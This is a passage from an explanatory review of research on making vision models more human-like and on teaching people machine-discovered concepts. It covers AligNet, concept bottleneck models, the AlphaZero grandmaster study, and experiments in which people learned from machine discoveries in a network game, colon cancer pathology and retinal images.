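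Gains were smaller on other kinds of unfamiliar image. Average accuracy rose by 1.8 points on images with noise, blur or other damage, and by 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The SigLIP models, however, got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on tests of this kind and sometimes lost accuracy. If stronger models generally gain less, the method's practical benefits could shrink as vision models improve.

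Most of the one-shot improvement also came from copying the teacher rather than from the human data. Fitting the teacher to human data added a small advantage, with better results in 80 of 110 comparisons. Human data may have mattered more in the tests with new breeds, because AligNet training improved even the teacher network itself there. AligNet is good evidence that developers can make vision models more human-like without making them less capable, but weaker evidence that becoming more human-like made them more capable.

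### Similarity that changes with context

AligNet gives each picture one fixed representation, but people compare things differently in different settings. For example, when choosing the odd one out from a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart, someone thinking about animals would pick the canoe, and someone thinking about transport would pick the dog.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, built this into a model by adding a context picture. The similarity between images $i$ and $j$, given context picture $c$, is

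$$s_{ij \mid c} = x_i^{\top} A_c\, x_j$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the images' representations and $A_c$ is a grid of weights that a small network calculates from the context picture. In a toy version with only two features, "animal" and "vehicle", the dog is $(1, 0)$, the canoe is $(0, 1)$ and the horse and cart is $(1, 1)$. With equal weights, the horse and cart is as similar to the dog as it is to the canoe. If a picture of a deer doubles the weight on "animal" and halves the weight on "vehicle", its similarity to the dog becomes 2 and its similarity to the canoe 0.5. The canoe is now the odd one out. Born and colleagues give a real example with a deer, in which their model chose the canoe, as the human participant had, while a version without context chose the dog.

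They trained the model on about a million judgements and tested it on 125,710 others. The table shows how often it gave the human answer, compared with the unmodified model and with a version fitted to the same judgements but without the context picture.

| Starting model | Unmodified | Fitted, no context | Fitted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 after AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
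| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP after AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT after AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added 7 to 10 points in every row. Once the models had context, AligNet training made almost no further difference for SigLIP but still added 13 points for ViT.

Part of the benefit comes from how Born and colleagues built the dataset. The original participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it, rather than picking an odd one out. Born and colleagues turned each answer into triplets containing the two chosen images and one rejected image, with the central picture as context and the rejected image as the correct answer. Someone could therefore do well just by picking the image least like the central picture, which the models without context did not see. Born and colleagues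 acknowledge that their conversion assumes the two chosen images are more like each other than like the rejected one, which participants were not asked to judge.

The study still identifies a limit of fixed representations. A single similarity score can't capture two ways of categorizing the same object. For example, a self-driving car should treat a horse and cart as an animal when judging whether it might bolt, and as a vehicle when judging how wide it is.

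### Models that reason through named concepts

Matching human judgements doesn't show which concept led to a particular answer, and it may not make a model easier to understand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested whether, among six vision models, those that relied on the same parts of an image as people did also had more interpretable representations. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, and none was significant. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but developers can't assume that a more human-like model will be more interpretable.

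Concept bottleneck models make the concepts explicit. One part of the network takes an image $x$ and gives a score $\hat{c}$ for each item on a list of concepts that people have named. Another part sees only those scores and uses them to produce the answer $\hat{y}$:

$$x \rightarrow \hat{c} \rightarrow \hat{y}$$

Pang Wei Koh, Been Kim and colleagues named the design in 2020, when they tested it on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks and became more accurate when people corrected the models' concept scores.

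A version of the wolf detector shows how a correction works. Suppose its concepts are "long legs", "broad muzzle" and "curled tail", each with a score from 0 to 1, and it labels an animal a wolf if this total is above 1:

$$2 \times \text{long legs} + 2 \times \text{broad muzzle} - 3 \times \text{curled tail}$$

A husky stands with its tail partly hidden, and the network gives scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The total is 1.9, so the detector reports a wolf. A park ranger who can see that the tail is curled changes the last score to 1. The total drops to −0.8 and the answer changes to husky. With an ordinary network, the ranger could reject the answer but could not easily correct the reason for it.

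This only works if the scores mean what their names suggest. Often they also carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose engineers train both parts of the detector together on photographs in which every wolf stands in snow. "Snow" is not on the list of concepts, but it would help the detector get the right answers. The network could learn to give animals with long legs a score of 0.9 in snow and 0.7 on grass. Both scores count as a correct yes, so a check of the concepts would find nothing wrong. The final part could then calculate

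$$10 \times \text{long legs} - 8$$

and report a wolf whenever the result is positive. The result is 1 in snow and −1 on grass, so the detector has become a snow detector again, with "long legs" as its stated reason. Correcting it can now make it worse. If a ranger sees a long-legged husky on grass and raises the score from 0.7 to 1, the result becomes 2 and the husky becomes a wolf.

Engineers can block this route by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. Training the two parts separately also helps, because the first part then gets no reward for encoding extra information about the answer in its scores. Those scores can still happen to vary with the background, though, and the final part can learn to use that variation. Both remedies may reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Some designs recover the lost accuracy by letting extra, unnamed information through,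 but then the named concepts no longer fully explain the answer.

Writing the list of concepts and labelling examples of each takes a lot of work, so some later versions use a language model to suggest concepts and an image-and-text model to score them. This makes the method practical for much larger tasks. But the scores then depend on how the image-and-text model applies the label "curled tail", which may differ from how a ranger would apply it.

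A concept bottleneck that works perfectly also limits the system to concepts people already have. The leaked information in the wolf detector was a worthless shortcut, but in a network that reads X-rays it could be a real sign of disease that no doctor has named. Removing the leak would then make the network easier to correct but worse at diagnosis. It would be better to identify the extra information before deciding whether to block it or name it.

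### Whether more human-like is better

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, by Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, offers a theory of why moderate alignment could be worse than either extreme. Suppose Alice can see a new object and Bob can't. She helps him work out where it belongs among familiar objects by answering questions such as "is it more like a dog than a fish?" Bob interprets each answer using his own sense of similarity, which reverses a fraction $\varepsilon$ of her comparisons. The useful information in each answer is then

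$$C = 1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

and the number of answers Bob needs grows in proportion to $1/C$. If he reverses 10% of comparisons, he needs 1.9 times as many answers as he would with perfect agreement. At 30% he needs 8.4 times as many, and at 50% no number of answers is enough. At 90%, the figure is back to 1.9, because Bob can assume that he has each answer the wrong way round and flip it.

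The theory explains the benefit of high alignment better than the benefit of low alignment. To benefit from low alignment, a network would have to systematically reverse most human similarity comparisons. A network whose similarities are unrelated to human ones would disagree with those comparisons about half the time, which is where the theory predicts the worst performance.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths found the U-shape by comparing 491 vision models with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. Robustness showed a similar pattern. By one measure of alignment, the five most human-like models averaged 60% accuracy on ImageNet-A, the five closest to average alignment scored 10%, and the five least human-like scored 31%. But these groups are small, and the models may differ in many other ways. For example, all the models in the BEiT family had very low alignment and learned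 well from few examples, so something else about their design or training may explain their success. The relationship was also weaker for pictures of clothes, and weaker again for handwritten digits, which look least like the photographs used to measure alignment.

AligNet partly tests the theory because it makes a model more human-like without changing its architecture. Some classifiers went from very low to high alignment, and their one-shot accuracy generally rose, which fits the U-shape. But this doesn't show that accuracy dips in between. Researchers could check by testing the same model at several points during training.

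Human concepts don't suit every task. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that models for protein folding, drug design and social network analysis should match the laws governing the system rather than human intuitions. A drug-design model that grouped molecules the way chemistry students do might be easier to follow but worse at finding drugs. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that perfect alignment would copy the flaws and contradictions in human judgements.

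Copying human mistakes matters most when people and machines check each other's work. Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each miss 10% of tumours. If their mistakes are independent, they will both miss only 1% of tumours, and a hospital that follows up every scan flagged by either one will catch 99%. If they always miss the same tumours, the hospital will catch only 90%, no more than the radiologist would catch alone. Following up more scans also means more false alarms, and the AI's second opinion is useless if the radiologist always overrules it.

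Making models more human-like can also make them more like each other. Avitan and Golan tested vision models whose similarity structures typically had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 with one another before the models were fitted to human judgements. Fitting made these structures more similar, and Muttenthaler and colleagues saw the same convergence after AligNet training. A hospital that used two retrained models as independent checks might therefore get less protection than it expected, although similar representations needn't lead to identical mistakes.

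The robustness tests could easily miss this loss. ImageNet-A contains photographs that people tend to classify correctly and models misclassify, so a model that becomes more human-like should improve on it. A fairer assessment would also include images that people get wrong and the original model gets right, and count how many the retrained model still gets right. If the number fell, a hospital could use the retrained model to communicate with doctors and keep the original as a second reader.

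## The AlphaZero experiment with chess grandmasters

AligNet and concept bottleneck models start from concepts that people already have, whereas Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, for concepts that people lacked. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players. They released a preprint in October 2023 and published the final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), in PNAS in March 2025.

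AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, along with an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and AlphaZero plays the move that comes out best. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but Tom McGrath and colleagues recovered many human chess concepts from its network's activations, as they reported in 2022 in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. Schut and colleagues later looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players don't have.

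### Turning a plan into a vector

The researchers looked for concepts that explain a plan, meaning a sequence of moves with some purpose, rather than a feature of a single position. To find advanced concepts, they compared two versions of AlphaZero 75 points apart in Elo, the standard chess rating system. With that advantage, the stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions preferred different moves, since whatever caused the difference must have developed late in training.

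For each position, they ran the search and recorded the line of play that AlphaZero chose. They also recorded worse lines, which the search had rated lower or explored less. Every position along a line produces a list of activations in a given layer of the network. Call this list $z_t^{+}$ for the position $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ for the matching position in a worse line that branches off at move $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution to

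$$\min_{v}\ \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v\cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t\le T,\ j\le \tilde{T}$$

The constraints require the chosen line to score at least as high as each worse line at every step. The L1 norm, $\lVert v\rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it pushes most of them to zero. This implements the requirement in Schut and colleagues' definition that a concept contain nothing irrelevant. $T$ is the length of the chosen line, and $\tilde{T}$, usually five moves less, is the latest point at which a worse line can branch off.

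Suppose a layer had only two activations. Over two moves, the chosen line gives $(5, 3)$ and then $(6, 2)$, while a worse line gives $(3, 2)$ and then $(4, 3)$. The first activation is 2 higher in the chosen line both times. The second is 1 higher the first time and 1 lower the second time, so it doesn't help to separate the lines, and the sparsest vector ignores it. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the constraints as written above, so a working version needs some minimum margin. With a margin of 1, the answer here is $v = (0.5, 0)$.)

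Some plans work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. The concept is then more present in the worse line, so Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality. They also discard pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them may have been arbitrary.

The method needs no human labels. A LessWrong post, *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, points out its similarity to work on language models by Collin Burns and colleagues, who contrasted pairs of inputs to find a direction that correlates with truth. Burns has argued that such methods should still work on superhuman systems, where people can't supply the labels.

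It is easy to find a vector that separates a good line of play from a bad one, though. The layer that Schut and colleagues relied on most has 16,384 activations, and two lines supply far fewer constraints than that, so some vector will separate almost any such pair, even if the difference between them is specific to one position. Most of the evidence that a vector represents a reusable idea therefore has to come from the filters that Schut and colleagues applied next.

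### Teaching a weaker network first

The first filter tested teachability, which is how much a learner without the concept improves on unseen cases after seeing examples of it. Schut and colleagues searched for other positions where the same vector separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. They called these positions prototypes and split them randomly into training and test sets.

The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. It had to have learned chess but not the concept, so for each concept the researchers took the latest version that agreed with the finished AlphaZero on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained this student to match the finished AlphaZero's move probabilities on the training prototypes, then counted how often the two agreed on the test prototypes.

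After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. Because any training from a stronger player might have helped the students, Schut and colleagues trained others on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the best moves supplied. These students improved much less on the concept.

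Students who had studied prototypes also improved more on random positions than students who had studied random positions. Prototypes may therefore be good training material in general, perhaps because they come from positions that the slightly weaker AlphaZero got wrong. This makes it harder to tell how much of a student's progress came from one particular idea.

This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so it isn't the share of ideas that students tried and failed to learn.

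### Checking that the ideas were new

A teachable idea might already be familiar to every grandmaster. Schut and colleagues say that novelty is partly subjective, because a new chess idea will usually resemble known ones, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage, and has to be described in existing words. They looked for a more objective measure of novelty in the network itself.

Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network and computed the rank of the activations in several layers. Rank is the number of independent directions the activations cover. An activation that always equals the sum of two others does not increase the rank. They use rank as an informal stand-in for the number of concepts.

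| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Largest possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games cover about 5% more directions than human games in layer 19 and 3% more in layer 23, so Schut and colleagues looked for new concepts in those two layers. They rejected the explanation that AlphaZero's games contain more varied positions, because the input from those games has a slightly lower rank than the input from human games.

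That comparison may miss the variety that matters. There are 736 possible combinations of piece and square (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares, excluding pawns on the first and last rows). Both input ranks could be near 730 just because almost every combination occurs somewhere in any large set of games. If so, games with stranger arrangements of pieces would look no more varied at the input, but could still produce more varied activations deeper in the network.

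The second filter gave each concept its own novelty score. Schut and colleagues took the $k$ main directions from the grandmasters' games, $u_i^{h}$, and the $k$ main directions from AlphaZero's, $u_i^{a}$, and measured how well each set could reproduce the concept vector:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

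Suppose the concept vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the main direction from human games is $(1, 0)$, and the main direction from AlphaZero's games is $(0, 1)$. The human direction reproduces the 0.6 but misses the 0.8, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. AlphaZero's direction misses only the 0.6, which leaves 0.36. The novelty score is the difference, 0.28, and a positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every value of $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving 17 or 18 of the original 1,000.

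The test was lenient in one respect, because Schut and colleagues had extracted the concept vectors from AlphaZero's games, which gave the main directions in those games an advantage in reproducing them. The human data are also AlphaZero's activations, recorded for positions that grandmasters reached. They contain no information about what the grandmasters were thinking, and a player may know an idea well without having had a chance to use it. Passing the test is reasonable evidence that a concept is more characteristic of AlphaZero's play than of grandmasters' play, but it can't establish that no grandmaster had the concept.

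### Four players and thirteen concepts

Schut and colleagues then worked with four grandmasters, who ranked in the top 0.004% of internationally rated players and all held or had held a world championship title. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a 2024 post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The paper gives the players' scores without their names. Kramnik had already written two papers about AlphaZero with three of the study's authors.

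In the first phase, each player tried to solve a set of puzzles, four for each concept. In the second, the players saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. They never saw a name or description for any concept, or learned which puzzles belonged together. Schut and colleagues compared this method to ordinary chess training, in which students solve puzzles on a theme. Leaving out descriptions also avoided the risk of explaining an idea badly.

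Three players worked on three concepts each and the fourth worked on four. No two players shared a concept, so there were 13 concepts in total and 52 puzzles per phase. The preprint gives the scores as percentages, and the journal gives the number of puzzles.

| Player | Before teaching | After teaching | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
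| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
| **All** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** | **11** |

The two versions differ slightly on the fourth player's score after teaching. The journal version lists 7 of 15 (47%) and the preprint lists 7 of 16, but the journal version still gives the improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's score. In both versions, this player solved one more puzzle than before.

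All four players improved, and the total number of puzzles they solved nearly doubled. But 5 of the 11 extra puzzles came from player 1, who started at zero and so couldn't get worse. The other three went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 40.

The average improvement per concept was 0.85 puzzles out of four, which matches the total of 11 extra puzzles over 13 concepts. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the improvement about seven standard errors above zero, and call the result statistically significant. That standard error doesn't fit their other figures. They report that scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The least varied scores that fit these counts and add up to 11 are gains of two puzzles on five concepts, gains of one on three, and losses of one on two. Even then the standard error would be 0.32.

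With an error of 0.32, the improvement is 2.7 standard errors above zero. If the 13 concepts were independent, a result this far from zero would still be fairly unlikely to happen by chance (about 2%), but they aren't quite independent, because each player worked on several. A simpler test counts only whether scores rose or fell. Scores changed on 10 concepts and rose on 8 of them, and ten coin tosses give a split at least as uneven about 11% of the time. The data favour a real improvement, but the evidence is much weaker than the published error suggests.

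The grandmasters failed to improve on five concepts. Each score depends on four puzzles, so one more or one fewer correct answer could move a concept from one group to another. Schut and colleagues suggest that some puzzles may have been harder than others, some concepts may have been harder to teach, and players may have overthought their answers. A player who has just studied a dozen surprising solutions might well reject a correct move because it seems obvious.

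### A bishop move and a queen sacrifice

One of the concepts the grandmasters seem to have learned involves using weaknesses in the opponent's position to place one's own pieces better. The grandmaster who studied it solved none of the four puzzles before teaching and two of four afterwards.

In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural move that brings the piece into play and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5. In AlphaZero's line, Black attacks it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

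This small difference matters a few moves later, when AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, and a knight and a bishop are worth 6 together. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, but AlphaZero carries on bringing out its pieces. White is better after the sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but loses if the pawn is on h7.

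Another puzzle for the same concept starts with a quiet queen move. It prepares the sacrifice of a pawn in front of White's own king, where most players would want to keep it. The grandmaster missed this plan too. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the player called the queen move useful but said the pawn advance was "not natural".

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious what the two plans have in common. To learn more, they graphed how the new concept relates to concepts that people have already labelled. It was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which fits the examples but would also fit many ordinary plans. They describe another concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". In their example, most players would continue an attack on the king, while AlphaZero slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board.

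So a grandmaster may have learned something from these examples that nobody can yet put into words. Without a description, the main evidence that each set of puzzles reflects a single concept is that the same vector selected all the puzzles in the set.

### Whether the players learned concepts

The Lichess post raises a different doubt. It suggests that grandmasters often know and notice the relevant idea, but reject the move because they miss something later in the line. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well. Provoking a weakness is a standard technique, and the choice between g5 and e3 depends on a queen sacrifice several moves away. A player who considered g5 but misjudged the sacrifice lacked calculating ability, which Schut and colleagues list as a separate source of superhuman play and deliberately set aside.

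Better calculation can't easily explain the improvement, however, because looking at a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions wouldn't make a world champion noticeably better at calculating. It might change which moves the champion chooses to calculate. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) reports that the sequences engines recommend are often beyond the cognitive limits of most players, especially non-experts, which was another reason to work with players who could follow long lines.

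The players might also have learned AlphaZero's general style. AlphaZero puts less weight on material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. After the second phase, a player could reasonably expect a puzzle's answer to be a quiet move or a strange sacrifice, and could solve some puzzles by looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players look for surprising ideas all the time and are probably harder to influence in this way than weaker players.

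That reply is only partly convincing. Top players do look for surprising ideas, but they could still have learned from AlphaZero's answers which kinds of surprise to expect. In the experiment with student networks, some students studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The same comparison would have helped here, but no grandmaster studied random positions. There was also no group that tried both sets of puzzles without teaching, so practice or a fresh start on the second day could also explain the results. Such comparisons are practical in chess. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) taught people two well-known tactics, forks and pins, and compared useful explanations with empty ones and with none.

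If the players absorbed AlphaZero's style, they may still have learned something valuable, because a habit of considering quiet moves and questioning the value of material could help in many positions. But this would be one broad lesson, already familiar from books about AlphaZero's games. It would not be evidence that they had learned any of the 13 concepts the method found.

The puzzles after teaching had to differ from those before it because the players had seen the answers to the first set. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, so neither set should have been easier on average. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, chance could easily have made one set harder than the other.

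Another difficulty is that a solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is a fair test of chess skill in positions where only one plan keeps the advantage, but in others a player could lose a point for choosing a different good move. A higher score therefore shows closer agreement with AlphaZero. The study didn't test whether the players won more games afterwards, so it doesn't establish the LessWrong post's conclusion that grandmasters can improve their own play by watching AlphaZero use these concepts.

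Schut and colleagues call the experiment a "preliminary human study" in their abstract and present it as a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up. They also note that the players had limited time and could not see how AlphaZero would answer their own moves. Being able to do so might have taught them more. The method also relies on straight directions and assumes that one concept explains each plan, although a plan may well combine several.

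Later papers describe the result more confidently than the original study did. Schut and colleagues wrote that the grandmasters "may acquire" the concepts. Hewitt and colleagues, including Schut's co-author Been Kim, wrote that the concepts were "successfully taught" and had proved "alien, but learnable". *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) cites the study as evidence of machine-specific concepts that are transferable to humans. The study makes it plausible that the concepts are machine-specific and that humans can learn them, but 11 extra puzzles are too few to establish either claim.

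### What other researchers have done since

No other team appears to have repeated the experiment with human players. An exact repetition would be difficult because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary and the players' individual answers are private, but the paper includes all the puzzles the grandmasters saw. Researchers could apply the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero that still competes at the highest level.

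*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder et al., 2025) applied a similar method to a different kind of chess program, a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The study looked for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, by finding sparse vectors that separated positions with each concept from positions without it. For well-defined concepts, these vectors classified about 80–85% of positions correctly in the early layers, but typically only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18.

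Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. This fits Schut and colleagues' decision to search for new concepts near the end of the network, but it doesn't show that new concepts are there. The last layers have to produce a move, and a network could drop information about the centre once it has used it, so the absence of a human concept in those layers isn't evidence of a machine-only one.

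They also tested whether the network's concepts carry over to Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces so that memorised openings are no help. Experts labelled 240 positions for this test. Vectors fitted to standard chess lost between 4 and 11 percentage points when applied to Chess960. The abstract gives the loss as 10–20%, which overstates most of these results. Still, the drop suggests that a concept vector may not fully match the concept it is meant to capture, since a knight on a strong square is the same idea in both games. The AlphaZero study tested its concepts only on standard chess.

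More recent work has focused on explaining engines' moves in words, an approach Schut and colleagues avoided. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a shift from models that comment on a given move to models that choose a move and then explain it. It introduces a model, QUEEN, and argues that an explanation can only be as good as the move behind it. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) uses a language model to describe the important branches of an engine's strategy and measures how well a player can follow the description.

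Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, come closest to the original question. They score an explanation by whether the patterns it describes generalise to new positions. Leading language models did surprisingly badly when simply asked to explain a move, and often relied on superficial board features. Their method, BinProp, looks for properties that appear in one line of play but not another, much as Schut and colleagues did with activations. It nearly tripled the average score without further training the models, and also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi.

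This kind of score would be a good addition to the grandmaster study because it tests a stated idea, not just agreement with an engine's move. But BinProp expresses its properties in ordinary language, so it is probably better at finding new combinations of familiar ideas than at finding unnamed ones. A pattern that generalises well according to an engine may also be too complicated for a person to use at the board.

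## Other evidence from people who learned from machines

The grandmaster study had four learners and no comparison group. Other researchers have taught machine discoveries to dozens or hundreds of people, and some of them assigned participants to groups at random. But their lessons were much simpler than a chess plan, and several used ideas that people already had.

### A strategy handed down through five generations

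Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, built a game whose best strategy goes against a common human habit. The player makes ten moves through a network of linked points, and each link adds −50, 0, 100, 200 or 400 points. Someone who always takes the most rewarding link on offer can earn up to 2,000. The links worth 400 lie behind at least three losses of 50, so a player who accepts those losses at once can earn up to

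$$3 \times (-50) + 7 \times 400 = 2{,}650$$

Players see only the links that lead out of points they have reached, so they can't tell in advance what lies behind a loss.

A small neural network learned this strategy by trial and error in about five minutes. It also saw only the links in front of it, and it did no explicit planning. Its advantage was that it practised for 20,000 rounds on a set of 1,000 networks, whereas people in the first generation practised on six. Early in training it settled on the short-sighted strategy, as people do, and found the better one later.

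Brinkmann and colleagues recruited 1,155 people online and randomly assigned them to 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three players in the first generation were machines, and the other 15 populations were entirely human. From the second generation on, each person saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves, and tried the same networks alone. Then they solved four new networks for the next generation to watch. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones. Nobody saw the same network in two trials, so memorising a route did not help.

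None of the 195 people in the first generation found the strategy, and only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations did. In all 15 mixed populations, at least one person learned it in the generation after the machines, and it survived to the last generation in 9 of them.

The benefit of learning from machines shrank as people passed on what they had learned. People who could learn directly from machines scored about 405 points more per network than their counterparts in the all-human populations. By the last generation, the difference was about 229 points, with a 95% interval from 72 to 407.

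Between 30% and 50% of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations wrote that they accepted losses deliberately, while almost nobody in the all-human populations did. The next generation never saw these notes, so the strategy spread by demonstration alone. Some of the other players may have followed it without describing it, and some probably never learned it.

Random assignment makes this the clearest demonstration that people can learn a machine's discovery, use it on new cases and pass it on. But it's a poor example of a machine-only concept, because accepting a loss now for a gain later is a familiar idea to anyone who has paid for a training course. The players lacked enough experience of this game to see that the idea applied. The only human discovery of the strategy supports this reading. It came in the fourth generation of an all-human population, and four players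 in the next generation learned it, so the strategy could spread without a machine once somebody had it.

Brinkmann and colleagues also had to tune the game's difficulty. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help, and couldn't learn or pass on strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The final version is between these extremes. The experiment therefore shows that some discoveries are too hard for people to make but easy enough to teach, but not how many real machine discoveries are like that. Brinkmann and colleagues consider AlphaFold's discoveries too hard to teach, since its predictions about proteins have not yet given people new intuitions.

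They also ran a simulation in which machines made discoveries 1,000 times faster than people. The machines left a lasting benefit only when a strategy was hard to discover and no more than moderately hard to pass on. Learners also had to copy the best performer of the previous generation, because the benefit disappeared when they copied someone at random. In the game, a player's average score showed who was worth copying, but outside games it is often much harder to tell.

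### A warning sign in colon cancer slides

In medicine, one such discovery mattered outside an experiment. Researchers trained a network to predict how long patients with colorectal cancer would survive, using microscope slides of their tumours. They then grouped small patches of the slides by visual similarity and looked for groups that were associated with high-risk predictions. One group showed poorly developed tumour cells next to fat cells, a pattern the researchers named the tumour adipose feature.

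L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, tested whether people could use a feature derived by machine learning. Two pathologists studied and discussed example patches, then practised on archived cases until they applied the feature in the same way. They then examined slides from 258 patients with stage II or III colon cancer, without knowing who had survived, and graded the feature as absent, present in one place, present in several places, or widespread.

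Within eight years, the records showed 40 deaths among the 63 patients with the widespread feature and 81 among the other 195. After adjustment for cancer stage, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (95% interval 1.23 to 2.85). Patients who had the feature in only one place or several places showed no clear increase in death rate, with ratios of 0.91 and 1.00, though both estimates were imprecise. The extent of the pattern is therefore what helps with prognosis, and a pathologist who noted only whether it was present would lose most of the information.

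The two pathologists also agreed fairly well with each other. Before they discussed their differences, they agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. Two people who each marked 24% of cases at random would agree about 63% of the time. Kappa, a statistic that accounts for this, was 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappa values of only 0.23 to 0.28 for an established part of the examination, spotting tumour cells in blood or lymph vessels on ordinary stained slides.

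This study is weak evidence about learning because its two learners both co-wrote the paper, neither was tested before the teaching, and there was no untrained pathologist for comparison. It mainly shows that the feature still predicts survival when a person scores it, at a hospital that had no part in the discovery. The chess study could not show as much, because it compared the grandmasters' answers only with AlphaZero's own moves, while this study compared the pathologists' answers with what happened to patients.

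The tumour adipose feature fits Schut and colleagues' definition of a concept well, since it groups cases and helps with new ones. Nobody yet understands its biological significance, so a concept can be useful to people before they can explain it.

It is doubtful that this was ever a machine-only concept. Pathologists had independently described a sign called SARIFA, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue in between, and found that it predicts worse outcomes. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) compares SARIFA with the machine-learned feature and finds "striking similarities". The overlap makes it less likely that the feature is a quirk of one network. It also means that some experts could reach nearly the same idea with a microscope, and that a concept new to two pathologists in Italy may already be known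 to others.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

Unlike neural networks, ophthalmologists can't tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, even though they examine such photographs routinely. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) set out to identify which features the networks were using and teach people to see them.

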